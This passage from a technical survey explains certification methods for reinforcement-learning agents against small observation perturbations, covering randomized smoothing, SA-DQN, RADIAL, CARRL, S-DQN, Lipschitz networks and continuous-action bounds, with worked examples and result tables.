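Here Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are the two highest averages. The radius depends heavily on the range of possible Q-values. Sun and colleagues give an example with averages of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 copies. After a correction for sampling error, the radius is 0.086 if Q-values can range from −3.5 to 3.5, but only 0.007 if they can range from −10 to 10.

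The exact range of a trained Q-network is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from sampled episodes and clip every Q-value to the estimated range before averaging. Because the clipped values cannot leave that range, the certificate is valid for the policy that averages them, however poor the estimate. Sun and colleagues object that the true range is probably wider, which would make the radius too large, but clipping prevents this. An estimate that is too narrow can still make the agent play worse, because two actions whose Q-values both exceed Vmax, the top of the estimated range, become indistinguishable.

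Voting avoids the problem. The agent casts one vote per noisy copy for the action it prefers there, then takes the action with the most votes. The vote shares are probabilities, so the radius formula applies directly. Sun and colleagues use this rule, which they call hard smoothing, for their DQN agents. But voting doesn't account for how much better or worse one action is than another. Suppose going straight is slightly better on 60 of 100 noisy copies and leads to a crash on the other 40. The agent would go straight under voting, but would steer away if it averaged the Q-values.

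A steering angle can take any value in a range, so counting votes makes no sense. The angles can be averaged instead, but the bound on an average depends on the most extreme angles possible. The car in the earlier example steers by 10 × (3 − d) degrees at a reading of d metres, up to 30° either way. At 2.0 m, with σ = 0.2 m, the average angle is 10°. For errors of up to 0.1 m, the theorem bounds the smoothed angle between −1.7° and 19.4°, while the true range is 9° to 11°. The bound is loose because it must also hold for a policy that swings between full left and full right and averages 10°.

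Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, met the same difficulty with the box coordinates that an object detector outputs, and used the median instead. For any threshold y, the probability that the noisy output is at most y is itself a smoothed probability, so the theorem applies to it. A perturbation of length up to ε can raise this probability from Φ(−ε/σ) to at most Φ(0) = 0.5. So if y is the output at the percentile Φ(−ε/σ) before the perturbation, the median after the perturbation cannot fall below y. The same argument works for the upper end:

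percentile Φ(−ε/σ) at s ≤ median at s + δ ≤ percentile Φ(ε/σ) at s

For the car, ε/σ = 0.5, so the percentiles are the 31st and 69th. The noisy angles have a mean of 10° and a standard deviation of 2°, which gives a certified range of 9° to 11°. This range is exact. The calculation doesn't use any limit on the steering angle. The width of the range depends on how closely the outputs cluster around the median, and a few extreme outputs barely affect it.

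The median action can also change abruptly. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the base policy swerves 20° left on half the noisy copies and 20° right on the rest, the average angle is 0° and the car hits the obstacle. The median is one of the two swerves, but a tiny perturbation can switch it to the other, so the certified range correctly runs from −20° to 20°. For a robot with several joints, the method takes the median of each output separately, so the combined action may be one that the base policy never produced. Sun and colleagues use median smoothing for their PPO agents.

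### What a finite sample can prove

Computing p₁ exactly would take infinitely many copies, so the program draws m copies, computes a lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂, and puts these limits into the formula. Each limit has a small probability α of being wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality provides such limits for any average of independent numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the average of m of them exceeds its true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives the correction

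t = √(ln(1/α)/(2m))

Sun and colleagues use m = 100 and α = 0.05, so the correction is √(ln 20 / 200) ≈ 0.122. If all 100 copies vote for the same action, p₁ is at least 0.878 and p₂ at most 0.122. Since Φ⁻¹(0.878) ≈ 1.16, the radius is (σ/2)(1.16 + 1.16) = 1.16σ. This is the largest radius the method can certify with 100 copies, even for a network that always chooses the same action and whose true radius is infinite. Wu and colleagues draw 10,000 copies per step, which reduces the correction to 0.0122 and raises the limit to 2.25σ.

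The number of votes follows a binomial distribution exactly, so a better calculation is possible for votes. If the true probability is p, all m copies agree with probability pᵐ. For m = 100, solving p¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.9705, and Φ⁻¹(0.9705) ≈ 1.89. So with 95% confidence, p₁ is at least 0.9705, p₂ is at most 0.0295, and the radius is 1.89σ.

| Copies | Hoeffding correction | Largest radius with Hoeffding | Largest radius with the exact binomial bound |
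|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 1.16σ | 1.89σ |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 1.77σ | 2.75σ |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 2.25σ | 3.43σ |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 2.66σ | 4.01σ |

(All rows use α = 0.05 and a unanimous vote.)

The exact bound certifies a larger radius from 100 votes than Hoeffding's inequality does from 1,000. It also helps when the vote is split. With 90 votes out of 100 for one action and 10 for another, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.76σ and the exact bound gives 0.98σ. Sun and colleagues could therefore have certified larger radii from the same votes. On Pong, where they set σ to 0.1, the largest radius they could certify was 0.116, and the exact bound would have raised it to 0.189. Averaged Q-values are not counts, so the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to them. For medians, Chiang and colleagues use the binomial distribution to choose which of the sorted outputs to report. In the steering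 example with 100 copies, the 23rd smallest angle is a conservative estimate of the 31st percentile, and the 78th smallest is a conservative estimate of the 69th. Using these estimates widens the certified range from 9°–11° to roughly 8.5°–11.5°.

The guarantee also depends on how the program picks the leading action. Cohen and colleagues pick the leading class from a first batch of 100 copies and estimate its probability from a fresh batch of 100,000, because a class may lead in one batch partly by luck. Wu and colleagues use the same copies for both steps. This hardly matters when one action is far ahead, but a strict 95% guarantee would have to allow for an unlucky estimate of any action, not only of the top two.

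The certificate applies to an ideal smoothed policy that chooses actions using exact probabilities, but a real agent takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the two leading actions almost tied. If their true probabilities are 51% and 49%, a vote of 100 copies picks the wrong action about four times in ten.

Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains when a vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when voting over 100 noisy copies of each image, and on 1% with 10,000. The controller of a moving car can't abstain, and Wu and colleagues' agents always take the leading action. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear margin. With two actions, requiring the winner's expected share of the vote to be at least 60%, rather than just over 50%, shortens the radius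 by 0.25σ. A vote of 100 copies then picks the wrong action less than 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the adversary chooses its perturbation before the agent draws the noise. An adversary who can predict the noise can tailor the perturbation to those 100 copies.

### The cost of running a smoothed policy

An agent that draws 10,000 noisy copies of its observation at each of 500 steps, as in Wu and colleagues' Atari experiments, runs its network 5 million times per episode. The copies are independent, so a GPU can process them in large batches, but the computation still takes a long time. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, but 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 copies. An agent can likewise act on a vote over a few copies while its developers certify selected states offline with many more, if they leave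 a margin for the smaller vote's errors.

The certificate covers only the smoothed policy, so developers who want the guarantee have to deploy that policy, including its noise. If a task requires the agent to react abruptly at an exact distance from the wall, smoothing spreads that reaction over a distance of about σ.

The loss of reward can be severe if the base policy was not trained with noise. Noisy images are unlike its training data, so its outputs on them may be arbitrary. Sun and colleagues measured the loss on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner without any attack, on a scale where an ordinary DQN scores 1.00. Smoothing that DQN only at test time cut its average score to 0.42. An agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' robustness term fell from 0.95 to 0.35, so training against small worst-case perturbations had not made it robust to large random ones. PPO agents on the simulated robots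 Walker and Hopper lost less, and an ordinary one fell from 0.87 to 0.78. The loss also depends on the game. On Freeway, Wu and colleagues found three robustly trained agents that kept their score even at σ = 4, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Training on noise recovers much of the lost performance. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images. Chiang and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and first pass its input through a denoiser, a second network that removes most of the noise. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the detector together count as one base function. Sun and colleagues trained a denoiser for their ordinary DQN, and the smoothed agent scored 0.99.

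Salman and colleagues trained the base classifier on perturbations designed to fool its smoothed version. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%, with the certification method unchanged. Adversarial training of the base classifier alone did noticeably worse. A small certified radius may therefore be due to a base policy that handles noise badly rather than a loose bound.

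### Compared with bounds from the weights

Smoothing needs only the policy's outputs, whereas IBP and CROWN need the network's weights and a rule for every type of layer. Smoothing therefore works for a network of any size or design, and for a policy available only as a service. The base policy can also include steps that are not neural networks. For example, Chiang and colleagues smoothed a whole object detection pipeline, including the stage that discards overlapping boxes.

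Weight-based methods handle ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls equally easily. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every component certifies an ℓ2 ball, and Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger region can be certified from the class probabilities alone. To cover an ℓ∞ budget ε on d inputs, the ℓ2 radius must be at least ε√d. With 10,000 pixels and a budget of 1/255, the required radius is 0.39. At σ = 0.1, even a unanimous vote over 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 0.34, so smoothing can't reach the budget for which Zhang and colleagues certified Atari agents from the weights. For a robot with 16 state variables, the factor √d is only 4. Other kinds of noise suit other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric noise that certifies a region longer in some directions than in others, which would suit an observation that mixes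 metres with degrees.

Unlike a weight-based bound, a smoothing certificate can be wrong because of an unlucky draw of noise. With α = 0.05, up to 5% of the individual limits may fail, and the errors add up over an episode. Wu and colleagues put the confidence for N attacked states at (1 − α)^N, which here is 60% after 10 states and below 1% after 100. They argue that an attacker can usually disturb only a few steps, but their threat model allows a perturbation at every step, so this is an extra assumption.

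A stricter α removes the need for it at little cost. If each of 500 steps has an error probability of at most 0.0001, all 500 certificates hold together with at least 95% confidence. With 10,000 copies and a unanimous vote at each step, the largest radius falls from 2.25σ to 2.02σ under Hoeffding's inequality, and from 3.43σ to 3.11σ under the exact bound. (Smoothing the return of a whole episode takes a different proof, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, later perturbations can depend on the noise of earlier steps.)

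## Certifying that a discrete action does not change

Let a* be a DQN agent's choice at the undisturbed observation s, the action with the highest Q-value. The choice stays the same under every allowed perturbation if, for each rival action a,

min over ŝ in B(s) of [Q(ŝ, a*) − Q(ŝ, a)] > 0

The difference in brackets is the margin over that rival. Certifying the action at a state requires a positive lower bound on the margin over every rival, so an agent with 18 actions needs 17 such bounds at each state.

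This condition does not involve reward, so if a* is a bad action, the certificate guarantees that the agent keeps taking it. The condition also rules out harmless changes of action. If two actions have the same effect, their true Q-values are equal, so an accurate network has no margin between them to certify.

### Bounding the difference between two Q-values

The obvious way to check the condition is to bound each Q-value separately and test whether the lowest possible value for a* exceeds the highest possible value for every other action. This is valid, but it can fail even when the action cannot change. Suppose a network assigns the car a Q-value of 10d for going straight at d metres from the wall, and 9d + 1.5 for steering away. At 2.0 m the values are 20 and 19.5, so the car goes straight. With a sensor error of up to 10 cm, the first value lies between 19 and 21 and the second between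 18.6 and 20.4. These ranges overlap by 1.4, so the check fails. But the margin between the two values is d − 1.5, which never falls below 0.4. The ranges overlap only because the check compares the value of going straight at a reading of 1.9 m with the value of steering away at 2.1 m, and the sensor cannot give both readings at once.

An agent can often correct a wrong action one step later, so most of its future reward depends on the state and only a little on the next action. The Q-values of all actions then rise and fall together, and the margin between them is small compared with the part they share. Bounding each action's Q-value separately counts the uncertainty in the shared part twice.

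Bounding the margin directly takes almost no extra computation. The output layer computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons, so the margin is also a weighted sum, and each of its weights is the difference between the two actions' weights for that neuron. Suppose a hidden neuron can vary by 0.1 either way and has a weight of 5 for a* and 4 for the rival. That variation lowers the margin's lower bound by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 if the Q-values are bounded separately, but by only 0.1 if the margin is bounded directly. IBP gets this improvement only at the output layer. CROWN carries the difference back to the observation, so the two actions' contributions can cancel in earlier layers too.

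### SA-DQN and the action certification rate

Zhang and colleagues train the network to have a large worst-case margin, and call the resulting agent SA-DQN, for state-adversarial DQN. Their theory says to keep the agent's action probabilities at s and ŝ close together. For an agent that always takes the best-looking action, that distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They therefore use a hinge function of the margin as the regularizer, an extra term in the training loss:

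Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner maximum is the worst margin with its sign reversed, and c is a small positive constant. With c = 1 and a worst margin of 0.3, the term equals −0.3, and training pushes the margin wider. Once the worst margin exceeds 1, the term stays at −1 and that state stops affecting the regularizer.

The regularizer protects whichever action a* the network currently prefers, whereas the same training for an image classifier protects a supplied label. Early in training, the regularizer can therefore protect a poor action, and only the ordinary DQN loss counteracts this.

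The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations. PGD may miss the worst observation, so it can underestimate the maximum. A convex relaxation of the network gives an upper bound, and if that bound is below zero at some state, it certifies that state. The second method therefore trains the network on nearly the same quantity that is later used to certify it.

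They trained agents for 6 million frames on each of four Atari games and tested them at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The attacked scores below come from a 10-step PGD attack.

| Game | Convex: undisturbed | Convex: attacked | Convex: certification rate | PGD: undisturbed | PGD: attacked | PGD: certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0 |
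| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 0.984 | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 0.475 | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0 |

The certification rate is informative only when it is high, because agents with a rate of 0 can perform very differently under attack. An ordinary DQN had a rate of 0 on every game, and under attack its score fell to the minimum on both Pong (from 21 to −21) and Freeway (from 34 to 0). The PGD-trained agents also had a rate of 0 on these two games, but their scores fell by 30% on Freeway and not at all on Pong.

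On Freeway, the fully certified agent scored 30.0 without an attack, 12% below the ordinary DQN's 34.0, but its score provably can't fall under attacks within this budget. Whether the guarantee is worth the lower score depends on how likely attacks are, since the PGD-trained agent scores higher than the certified agent when there is no attack but lower when there is one.

In RoadRunner, more than half of the convex-trained agent's steps are uncertified, yet a 50-step attack did not lower its score either. As with the PGD-trained Pong agent, the attack may be too weak or the bounds too loose. The attack may also change the agent's actions, but only when the choice hardly affects the score. The certification rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

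An average rate also does not show how the uncertified steps are distributed across episodes. BankHeist's rate of 0.984 over 50 episodes could come from 49 fully certified episodes and one with a rate of 0.2, or from 16 uncertified steps in every 1,000, in which case no long episode would have a guaranteed score.

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Mirman and colleagues, 2019) treats a DQN's actions as labels and trains a second network to imitate them, using a certified defence designed for classifiers. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, this agent scored 32.5 points on Freeway under a weaker 4-step attack, more than SA-DQN did. On BankHeist it scored only 239 even without an attack, about a fifth of SA-DQN's score.

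### RADIAL's overlap loss

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which trains on separate bounds for each Q-value. For a state s with chosen action a, the DQN version adds up the following over all the other actions y:

max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) × max(0, upper(y) − lower(a) + η)

Here upper(y) is the IBP upper bound on Q(·, y) within the budget, lower(a) is the corresponding lower bound for a, and η is a safety margin. The first factor measures how much worse y looks than a at the undisturbed observation. The second measures how far the ranges for the two actions overlap.

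In the car example, the ranges for "straight" and "steer away" overlap by 1.4, so even with η = 0 the loss is 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. RADIAL therefore penalizes this state even though the action can't change. Its loss pushes the network towards separate ranges that don't overlap, which is a stronger condition than an unchanged action requires. A network that meets this condition is easy to certify, because even the crude check with separate bounds succeeds.

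The first factor is the more important difference from SA-DQN. If another action's estimated value is only 0.01 below the chosen action's, RADIAL hardly penalizes an overlap between the two, whereas SA-DQN's hinge loss requires the same margin c over every other action. RADIAL therefore concentrates on mistakes that would lose a lot of reward, but leaves near-ties uncertified. This seems sensible if the aim is to protect the score, but it relies on the network's own estimate of how much reward a mistake would lose.

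Sun and colleagues later attacked both kinds of agent on Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. On a scale where an ordinary DQN scores 1.00 when not attacked, the RADIAL agent averaged 0.95 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, 0.77 at 0.02 and 0.34 at 0.03. SA-DQN averaged 0.83, 0.30 and 0.21 at the same budgets. Each average is based on only five episodes per game.

### CARRL: the best guaranteed Q-value

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) proposed a different use of bounds in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CARRL, leaves the trained network as it is and changes how the agent picks an action. At each step it computes a lower bound on every action's Q-value over all the true states compatible with the observation, and takes the action whose lower bound is highest:

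action = the a that maximizes lower(a)

Suppose the car's network assigns a Q-value of 10 to "straight" and 8 to "steer away" at the current sensor reading. Within the sensor error, "straight" could have a Q-value as low as 2, while "steer away" has at least 6. An ordinary DQN goes straight, but CARRL steers away because that action has the higher worst-case value. The network's Q-value for the chosen action is then guaranteed to be at least 6 wherever the car really is within the sensor error.

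CARRL guarantees a valid lower bound on the value of whichever action it chooses, but it doesn't guarantee that the action stays the same. At a slightly different reading, the lower bounds might be 7 for "straight" and 6 for "steer away", and CARRL would go straight. An adversary who can shift the reading can therefore switch the action. Proving that the action doesn't change would require a second certificate that covers CARRL's decision rule as well as its network.

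Loose bounds can change how an agent behaves under CARRL, whereas in certification they only leave some proofs missing. If the bound for "straight" is too low by 5 and the bound for "steer away" is too low by 1, the car may steer away only because that action's Q-value is easier to bound. Bounding the margin between the two Q-values doesn't help, because CARRL compares the actions' separate worst cases, which may occur at different true states.

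This is probably why CARRL has worked best with few inputs. Wu and colleagues considered it suitable only for low-dimensional environments and tested it on Cartpole, where the observation is 4 numbers, and on a motorway driving task, where a 5 × 5 table describes the nearest vehicles. They set CARRL's ℓ2 budget to 0.1 for Cartpole and 0.05 for driving because those values gave the best results under noise and attacks. The budget therefore controls how cautious the agent is, as well as describing the threat. Too large a budget would make the agent plan for errors that its sensors never produce.

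### Certified radii along an episode

Wu and colleagues use smoothing to compute a certified radius at every step of an episode, and they report the share of steps whose radius is at least r. For a budget of r, this share is an action certification rate, though it applies to the smoothed policy and to ℓ2 perturbations. A curve of this share over all r is more informative than the single rate that Zhang and colleagues report at 1/255.

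The experiments ran ten episodes per game with agents from several training methods. On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest radii at every noise level σ up to 1. On Pong, the convex-trained SA-DQN had the largest radii, though radii were much smaller than on Freeway. More noise increased the radii of the RADIAL and SA-DQN agents on Freeway, but barely increased those of the ordinary DQN or of agents trained on noisy or attacked observations. Above σ = 1, the radii of the PGD-trained SA-DQN grew fastest, while RADIAL's fell slightly because more noise also brings the two best Q-values closer together.

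Wu and colleagues used the networks that Zhang and colleagues had released, so smoothing can be compared with bounds computed from the weights on the same PGD-trained SA-DQN. On Freeway, the bounds from the weights certified none of the agent's actions, but smoothing gave substantial radii. Those radii apply to the smoothed agent, which is a different policy, and don't show that the original network was robust. An attack at 1/255 had cut the original network's score from 33.9 to 23.7.

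On Pong, the radius is small when the ball sets off towards the opponent, rises after the opponent hits it back, and climbs quickly as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. This cycle repeats about every 80 frames in the episode that Wu and colleagues illustrate. The radius depends on the gap between the two best Q-values, which is wide when a wrong move would lose the point. So the steps that are hardest to certify tend to be those where changing the action does little harm. This suggests that RoadRunner's uncertified steps may matter little too, though Pong is a different game. A run of hard-to-certify steps can still matter, because an adversary who controls the paddle for the whole time the ball is travelling away could leave it too far away to reach the ball when it returns.

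Wu and colleagues also derive a weaker guarantee for states where the two best actions are nearly tied. The same formula, with the (k+1)-th best action in place of the runner-up, gives a radius within which the agent can only choose among its k best actions. Suppose the averaged Q-values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 0.60 for "straight", 0.55 for "left" and 0.20 for "right", and σ is 0.1. Leaving out sampling error, "straight" is certain only for perturbations up to 0.006. But up to 0.055 the car can only go straight or left. If the wall is on the right, that may be the guarantee that matters. (Their search for a lower bound on the return uses these larger sets of possible actions.)

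### What the assumed range of Q-values does to the radius

In Sun and colleagues' example, narrowing the assumed range of Q-values from [−10, 10] to [−3.5, 3.5] raises the radius from 0.007 to 0.086. For the wide range, rescaling turns the averages, 3 and −3, into (3 + 10)/20 = 0.65 and 0.35. The Hoeffding correction of 0.122 for 100 copies moves these to 0.528 and 0.472, which are almost equal. With σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.069 + 0.069) = 0.007. For the narrow range, the rescaled values are 0.929 and 0.071. The same correction moves them to 0.806 and 0.194, and the radius is 0.05 × (0.864 + 0.864) = 0.086.

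Much of this twelvefold difference comes from the small sample:

| Assumed range | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Exact averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| −3.5 to 3.5 | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.147 |

With the 10,000 copies that Wu and colleagues use, the narrow range gives a radius about four times as large as the wide range does.

If the agent averages its raw Q-values and the assumed range is too narrow, the certificate can be false. For example, a network's Q-value for the first action might be 10 on one side of a flat boundary and −10 on the other, with the signs reversed for the second action. If 65% of the noisy copies fall on the first side, the averages are 3 and −3. A perturbation of 0.039 towards the boundary makes them equal, but assuming a range of [−3.5, 3.5] would give a certified radius of 0.147, nearly four times too large.

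The clipping that Wu and colleagues use prevents this error. In the same example, it turns every 10 into 3.5 and every −10 into −3.5. The averages become 1.05 and −1.05, which rescale to 0.65 and 0.35, and the formula gives the correct radius of 0.039.

### Votes against averages

S-DQN, the voting agent of Sun and colleagues, needs no such range. Voting also shares an advantage with bounding the margin directly. Suppose Q-values range from 0 to 10 and, at the current state, the best action scores 5.5 and the runner-up 4.5 on every noisy copy. With 100 copies and σ = 0.1, every copy votes for the same action and the certified radius is 0.116. Averaging the Q-values of those 100 copies gives no certificate, because the gap of 1 is only 10% of the range and could be due to sampling error. Even with 10,000 copies, averaging certifies a radius of only 0.0095. Voting avoids the uncertainty about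 how good the state is, which remains in the averages, because each vote depends only on which action is better.

S-DQN also puts a denoiser in front of an already trained Q-network, and training changes only the denoiser. The loss combines the squared difference between the denoised and clean images with the ordinary DQN error, so the denoiser learns to restore the details that matter for the Q-values. On Sun and colleagues' hardware, training took about 12 hours, compared with 40 for SA-DQN and 17 for RADIAL, though S-DQN starts from a Q-network that has already been trained.

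They published the following certified radii. The "averaging" agents are existing networks smoothed with Wu and colleagues' method, without a denoiser. The second row gives results for adversarial training against an attack adapted to smoothing.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Undisturbed Pong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN, RADIAL base | 0.1044 | 0.1134 | 0.0576 | 21.0 |
| S-DQN, adversarially trained | 0.0502 | 0.0766 | 0.0520 | 20.6 |
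| S-DQN, ordinary DQN base | 0.0619 | 0.0774 | 0.0502 | 20.4 |
| RADIAL, averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | −21.0 |
| SA-DQN, averaging | 0.0615 | 0.0665 | 0 | −21.0 |
| Ordinary DQN, averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20.8 |
| Largest radius possible with 100 votes | 0.1163 | 0.1163 | 0.0582 | |

The best S-DQN agent reaches 90% of the limit on Pong, 98% on Freeway and 99% on RoadRunner. On Freeway, the limit is 0.1163, the radius given by a unanimous vote. A vote of 99 to 1 gives 0.1115, so the reported 0.1134 corresponds to less than one dissenting vote in 100. These figures depend mainly on the sample size, and the agent's true radii may be far larger. RoadRunner's radius is about half of Freeway's, mostly because Sun and colleagues used half as much noise there.

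The zeros have a similar cause. Wu and colleagues' algorithm can certify an action only if its averaged Q-value leads the runner-up's by at least twice the Hoeffding correction. This required lead is 2.4% of the assumed range with 10,000 copies, but 24% with the 100 copies that Sun and colleagues used, and few states have a gap that wide. RADIAL's zero on Freeway shows this most clearly. With 10,000 copies, Wu and colleagues found that RADIAL had the largest radii of any agent on that game. When Sun and colleagues attacked the smoothed RADIAL agent on Freeway, it scored 22.2 at every PGD budget up to 0.05, the same as without an attack. A zero in the table therefore means that the method proved nothing, and it is not evidence that the agent is fragile.

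The noise level also put the averaging agents at a disadvantage on Pong. Wu and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for that game, but Sun and colleagues used 0.1. At that level, all three averaging agents lost nearly every point even without an attack. SA-DQN still has a certified radius of 0.0615 at this noise level, about the same as the S-DQN agent that scores 20.4, so reporting radii without scores would make the two agents look equal.

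S-DQN has an advantage on Pong, but it is smaller than the table suggests. With σ = 0.03 and 10,000 copies, averaging cannot certify a radius above 0.068, however good the network. S-DQN's denoiser lets it play well at σ = 0.1, so it can exceed that limit. Sun and colleagues call 10,000 copies impractical, but that objection doesn't apply to offline certification. The comparison also changes both the denoiser and the voting rule. Testing the old agents with voting, or the new ones with averaging, would show how much each change contributes.

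### Networks with a built-in limit

Designing the network so that its outputs can't change quickly makes the certificate almost free. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) do this with SortRL, in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations via l∞ Lipschitz Policy Networks*. Each neuron adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and computes a weighted sum:

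output = w · sort(|x + b|), with |w₁| + |w₂| + … ≤ 1

If no input changes by more than ε, then no absolute value changes by more than ε, and neither does any entry of the sorted list. The weighted sum can't change by more than ε either, because the sizes of its weights add up to at most 1. The same holds after any number of layers. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can therefore lower the best action's output by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε, so the action stays the same if

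ε < (output of a* − output of the runner-up) / 2

One ordinary forward pass through the network gives the certified radius at a state. Because this is an ℓ∞ guarantee, the radius is not reduced by a factor of √d, as it is with smoothing on images.

The division by 2 again comes from bounding two outputs separately, as if one perturbation could lower the best action's output and raise the runner-up's, both at the maximum rate. If the two outputs usually move together, the true radius is larger. For ℓ2 perturbations and orthogonal layers, the difference between two outputs can change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation, so the radius is the gap divided by √2, which is 41% larger than separate bounds give.

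Multiplying all the outputs by 10 doesn't help, because the gap and the possible change both grow tenfold. To make the gap wide relative to the possible change, the network has to respond strongly to features that a small perturbation can't reproduce. In a game with a bright ball on a dark background, moving the ball changes a few pixels by much more than an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 allows. The car can tolerate less perturbation. If it should steer away at 1.4 m and go straight at 1.6 m, the certified radii at those two readings can't add up to more than 0.2 m under any method, because a reading covered by both would require two different commands.

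## Certifying how far a continuous action can move

For continuous actions, such as the car's steering angle or a robot's motor commands, a certificate guarantees that the action stays within a range rather than that it stays the same. This range, called an action bound, contains every action the policy can choose within the perturbation budget. Its usefulness depends on how small it is compared with the whole action space, and on whether small changes in action are harmless in the task.

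### Boxes and balls

A box has a lower and an upper limit for each output of the policy:

lᵢ(s) ≤ πᵢ(ŝ) ≤ uᵢ(s) for every ŝ in B(s)

Zhang and colleagues compute such limits for their DDPG agents. A ball has a single number U(s), which limits how far the whole action can move from the undisturbed one:

U(s) ≥ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖

The box is more informative than the ball because it shows which joints can move and in which direction, but the ball is easier to use in proofs. Any box can be converted to a ball centered on the undisturbed action, with the box's diagonal as the radius, since no two points in the box are farther apart than that. If the undisturbed action is at the center of the box, half the diagonal is enough.

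Either shape can contain actions that the policy never produces. Suppose the car steers by 10 × (3 − d) degrees at a reading of d metres and sets its throttle to 0.2d. At 2.0 m, with an error of up to 10 cm, the steering ranges from 9° to 11° and the throttle from 0.38 to 0.42. The box includes the sharpest steering together with the highest throttle, but the policy never combines them, because a reading of 1.9 m gives 11° and 0.38 and a reading of 2.1 m gives 9° and 0.42. If the car's safety depends on the steering angle plus 50 times the throttle, that sum is 30 at every reading, but the box allows it to range from 28 to 32.

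The remedy, as with two Q-values that rise and fall together, is to apply a linear relaxation such as CROWN directly to the combination of outputs that matters. Developers rarely know that combination for a walking robot, so the published results use boxes, which bound each output separately.

### Training for small action changes

Zhang and colleagues derive their training method for continuous actions from a theorem about lost return. It uses the total variation distance D between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If V is a policy's value without an adversary and Ṽ its value under the worst adversary, then at every state

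V − Ṽ ≤ α × (the largest D between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all s and all ŝ in B(s))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest absolute reward)

With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. But the discounted return always lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so no adversary can lower it by more than 200 times that amount. The theorem improves on this limit only if D is below about 0.01 at every state. For a PPO policy with one output, the mean action may then move by no more than a fortieth of its standard deviation. The theorem gives a reason to keep D small during training, but its bound is far too loose to certify a return in practice.

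For PPO, Zhang and colleagues replace D with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, because D is never more than √(KL/2) and KL has a simple formula for normal distributions. If output i has mean μᵢ and a standard deviation τᵢ that doesn't depend on the state, the regularizer is

½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ ((μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))/τᵢ)²

It measures each output's change in units of that output's own randomness. The agent trained with this term is called SA-PPO.

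DDPG outputs a single action with no randomness, so D equals 1 as soon as the action changes at all. Zhang and colleagues get round this by imagining normal noise with standard deviation σ added to each action. For small changes, D is then proportional to the distance between the two actions, and the regularizer for SA-DDPG becomes

√(2/π) (1/σ) Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂

(The usual definition of total variation gives half this constant. The difference has no effect, because a tuned weight multiplies the whole term.)

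Both formulas contain a maximum over all allowed observations. For SA-PPO, an ordinary gradient search starting at ŝ = s cannot move, because the squared change is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step. The noise moves the search off the starting point, but the search may still miss the worst observation. They also tried the convex relaxation they had used for SA-DQN, which yields certificates too. For this relaxation they mixed IBP with a CROWN-style backward pass, because training on IBP bounds alone is often unstable.

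The certificates published with SA-PPO cover only agents trained with the convex relaxation. Under the strongest of five attacks, the SGLD versions scored higher than the convex versions on all three robots, for example 2,468 against 2,076 on Walker2d and 6,074 against 4,690 on Humanoid. A developer may therefore have to choose between better results under attack and a proof.

### The certified ranges for DDPG

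Zhang and colleagues normalized every action to lie between −1 and 1, so a range of width 2 excludes no action. The table gives their averages over 50 episodes for ordinary DDPG and for SA-DDPG trained with the convex relaxation. The budget is an ℓ∞ limit on changes to the state variables, each divided by its standard deviation.

| Task (number of outputs) | Budget ε | Average width: DDPG | Average width: SA-DDPG | Widest output: DDPG | Widest output: SA-DDPG | Diagonal: DDPG | Diagonal: SA-DDPG |
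|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (8) | 0.2 | 1.386 | 0.057 | 1.734 | 0.104 | 3.972 | 0.181 |
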